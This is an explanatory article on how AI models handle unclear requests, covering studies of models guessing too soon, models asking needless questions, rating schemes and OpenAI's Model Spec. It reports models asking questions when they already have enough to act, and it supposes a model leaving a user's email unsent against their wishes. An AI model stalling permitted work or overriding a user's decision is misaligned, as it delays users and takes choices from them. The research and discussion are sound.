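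| Average per picture | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity score compares two images, with 1 being a perfect match, so both gains are small. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large as the other. People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, but they read and wrote more because its questions and their replies were longer. A developer who counted only questions would overstate how much effort the assistant saved.

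### Guessing too soon

By default, many models don't ask enough questions. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on shopping, professional work and computer tasks. A simulated user began with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from someone who wanted a particular toy excavator. The model could talk to the user until it was ready to start. The researchers then checked which of 15 similar tasks it believed the user wanted.

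On average, the models picked the right task 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks. People who took the assistant's place were right 48% of the time. Some models did better than that in a single area (Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61% on computer tasks), but none did well in all three. The same models scored between 81% and 88% on the shopping tasks when the request was complete, so the tasks themselves were not the obstacle.

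GPT-5.4 started work after about one or two turns in every area and picked the right product only 13% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B talked to the user for six to eight turns but still picked the right product only 16% of the time. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning or set it as low as possible, which may have hurt their results. However, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' findings suggest that more reasoning would not have led the models to ask more questions.

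The obvious remedy is to tell a model to ask. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tried this at Microsoft. Their simulated user has a short list of preferences that together determine one reading of the request. For a question about senior staff, the list might include whether "senior" refers to age, rank or joining date. If the model makes a wrong assumption, the user corrects it. If the model asks about anything not on the list, the user tells it to use its best judgement. The researchers called a conversation clean if it contained no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

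The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

| Instructions | Clean conversations | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 31.8% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.90 |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 24.6% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.20 |
| Tuned instructions | 39.5% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.10 |

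When told to ask, the model made about two-thirds fewer wrong assumptions, but it kept repeating questions and its final answers were slightly less accurate. The researchers tuned the instructions with an automated tool that reviewed 600 conversations from their three test sets, found recurring mistakes and rewrote the prompt, which helped on all three sets. The plain instruction to ask did help on a set of requests for charts, raising clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%, close to the 32.0% that the tuned instructions achieved. Those requests left more unspecified, so the model had more to ask about.

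### Asking when any reading would do

Li and colleagues found the reverse problem in newer models. They wrote 4,320 small planning problems about dividing up objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. The problems came in similar pairs. In one problem of each pair, the model had enough information to act. In the other, it had to either ask or, if no solution met all the requirements, propose relaxing one of them. They used exact solvers to determine which response was right, so the scores did not depend on another model.

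GPT-6-Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on problems where it already had enough information to act. Its error rate was 14% on those problems and less than 1% on the rest. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them on problems where it could have acted. Both models were good at detecting missing information but much worse at recognizing when it didn't affect what they should do.

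The wording of the task had a surprisingly large effect. On a set of more closely matched pairs, GPT-6-Astra got both problems in a pair right 76.7% of the time, and 98.3% of the time when the instructions spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. The extra text did not reveal which response was right, so it may have helped by making the model check whether it could produce a valid action before asking a question.

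Differences in instructions and models may explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. Li and colleagues listed asking among the allowed responses, while Dutta and colleagues' default instructions did not mention ambiguity. A model may overlook an ambiguity if its instructions don't mention the possibility, and ask too readily if they list asking as an option. The studies also used different generations of models, and newer models may be more inclined to ask. Either way, a test that contains only unclear requests would give a perfect score to a model that always asks, a problem that Li and colleagues' pairs avoid.

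### How ratings can discourage questions

Models may seldom ask what a request means, partly because of how people rate their answers. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to "make this shorter". One is a one-page letter, and the other asks how short it should be. Seventy raters have one page in mind, so the letter is worth 10 points to them and the question 9, because it delays the letter. The other 30 have a different length in mind, so the letter is worth −5 to them and the question 9. The letter wins 70% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on them would score it higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. But averaged over all 100 raters, the question is worth 9 points and the letter only 5.5. The financial aid example had the same problem, because counting votes hid the aid from the students who needed it.

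Even this example gives the question an advantage by assuming that raters imagine what would come next. A rater who judges only the text on the screen would compare a finished letter with a reply that contains no letter.

There is little direct evidence that training on ratings of single answers teaches models not to ask what a request means. The language model that judged WildBench usually marked models down for asking what a request meant, but Zhang and colleagues found only six such cases, and the judge was not a person. Dutta and colleagues saw models try to answer on the first turn unless told otherwise, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. A model could also learn this habit from written example answers that contain few questions. To test the explanation properly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on ratings of single answers and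 the other on ratings of whole conversations, and compare how many questions each asks.

Developers can avoid the problem by rating clarifying questions by the answers they lead to. Pranav M R and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi that does this for ambiguous requests. It simulates users who mean different things by the same request, gives each user's reply to the model, and gives the highest rating to the question that best helps the model reach the answer each user wanted. In the letter example, asking about length would lead to the right version for all 100 raters, while the one-page letter would be right for only 70.

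### What simulated users can show

Most of these results come from simulated users. Researchers know exactly what a simulated user wants, so they can count the details a model recovered or the wrong assumptions it made. They can also repeat the same conversation with several models and run far more conversations than people would sit through. Pranav M R and colleagues' training would have been impractical without simulated users, and its benefits carried over to people, which is good evidence that models can learn something useful from practicing with them.

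A language model that simulates a user can invent preferences or reveal more than it was asked. For this reason, Dutta and colleagues limited their simulated user to a fixed list of preferences, and they say they were not trying to imitate real users faithfully. Checking simulated users against people helps. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer with those of human annotators, who agreed in 72 of 89 cases.

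Researchers learn least from simulated users about how much a question bothers people. In the letter example, the decision to ask depended on the penalty for a question being 1 and not 5. A simulated user does not get bored or annoyed, so researchers have to make that number up. Pranav M R and colleagues modeled impatience with a simulated user who stopped answering after a random number of questions, whatever the questions were about. Training with this user gave no clear advantage, even when the test user was equally impatient. Real participants instead gave fewer answers to the assistant that asked better questions. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, which a random limit cannot reproduce.

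A simulated user also has a fixed goal from the first message. The human participants had one too, since they could look at the target photograph whenever they liked. They still left out enough details for good questions to help, but they didn't have to decide what they wanted.

### Written guidance in place of questions

A developer can also write down how a model should interpret unclear requests, so that it needs to ask less often. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026 around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word. In ordinary cases, OpenAI still wants its models to treat what a person asks for as the best available sign of what that person values, within limits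 that OpenAI and the application's developer set.

A new subsection of the Spec covers other evidence, including earlier conversations and stored memories (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Such evidence can make a question unnecessary. If the user has asked for one-page letters many times, the system's confidence might rise from 70% to 95%. Acting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, slightly more than asking. But a habit from business letters may not apply to a letter of condolence. Under the guidance, models should not generalise too far from a user's history or let it override the details of a request (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

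Mowshowitz also describes what the Spec advises the model to do when a request remains unclear: cover the plausible readings if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. The Spec also advises checking with users who might not stand by their request on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out what they may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will choose as a decision they have already made.

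That rule limits how far a model may act on the calculation above. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a user will regret sending an email. If only points counted, its best choice might be to leave the email unsent. Under the Spec, it can raise the matter, but the user decides. This addresses Armstrong and Mindermann's worry about a robot that takes control away from the person it serves, but it also means that people will send some emails they regret.

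Written guidance has an advantage over a trained habit because outsiders can read it and object. It does not include probabilities or measures of how bad each outcome would be, so the model still has to judge when a request is unclear enough to ask about. Worked examples could help with that, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where instructions run out, which is harder to test than whether they follow a rule.

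### When people find out what they want by seeing it

All of these methods assume that the user knows the answer to the question. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Me Clarify* that people may be unable to say what they mean at the start. They may not notice the distinctions that matter until they see their own description applied. Someone who asks for the most original essays in a pile could mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure, and may never have had to choose between them.

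Asking such a user is worth less. In the letter example, suppose the user's reply matches what they will turn out to want only 80% of the time. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 6, barely more than the 5.5 for acting at once. If the reply is right only 70% of the time, it is no better than the system's own guess, and asking is worth 4.5. Asking again would not help much, because the user has nothing new to go on.

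Holter and colleagues built AttriFy, a system that gives people something to react to. It first estimates how many different meanings a description allows, and asks questions if there are many. Their preliminary study supports using this estimate, because people broadly agreed on which descriptions were vaguer and interpreted those in a wider range of ways. AttriFy then turns the description into a small program that scores every text in the collection. The user looks at the scores and accepts, rejects or changes the program. For example, a person who sees a badly argued but oddly formatted essay ranked first learns that they did not mean unusual structure.

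If a user asks for a shorter letter, the assistant can write a quick draft instead of first asking what "shorter" means. If the draft is easy to correct, this takes little effort, and the user can give a better reply after seeing it. This does not work for actions that are slow or impossible to undo. An assistant that is unsure how to clean up a desktop could instead list the files it plans to delete.

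The first thing a system shows can also shape what the user wants. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance can steer people towards particular aspects of a description and leave others unexplored. A user who sees a one-page draft may decide that one page is fine, although they would have been happier with a paragraph. Their approval would then go into the training data as a preference for one page.
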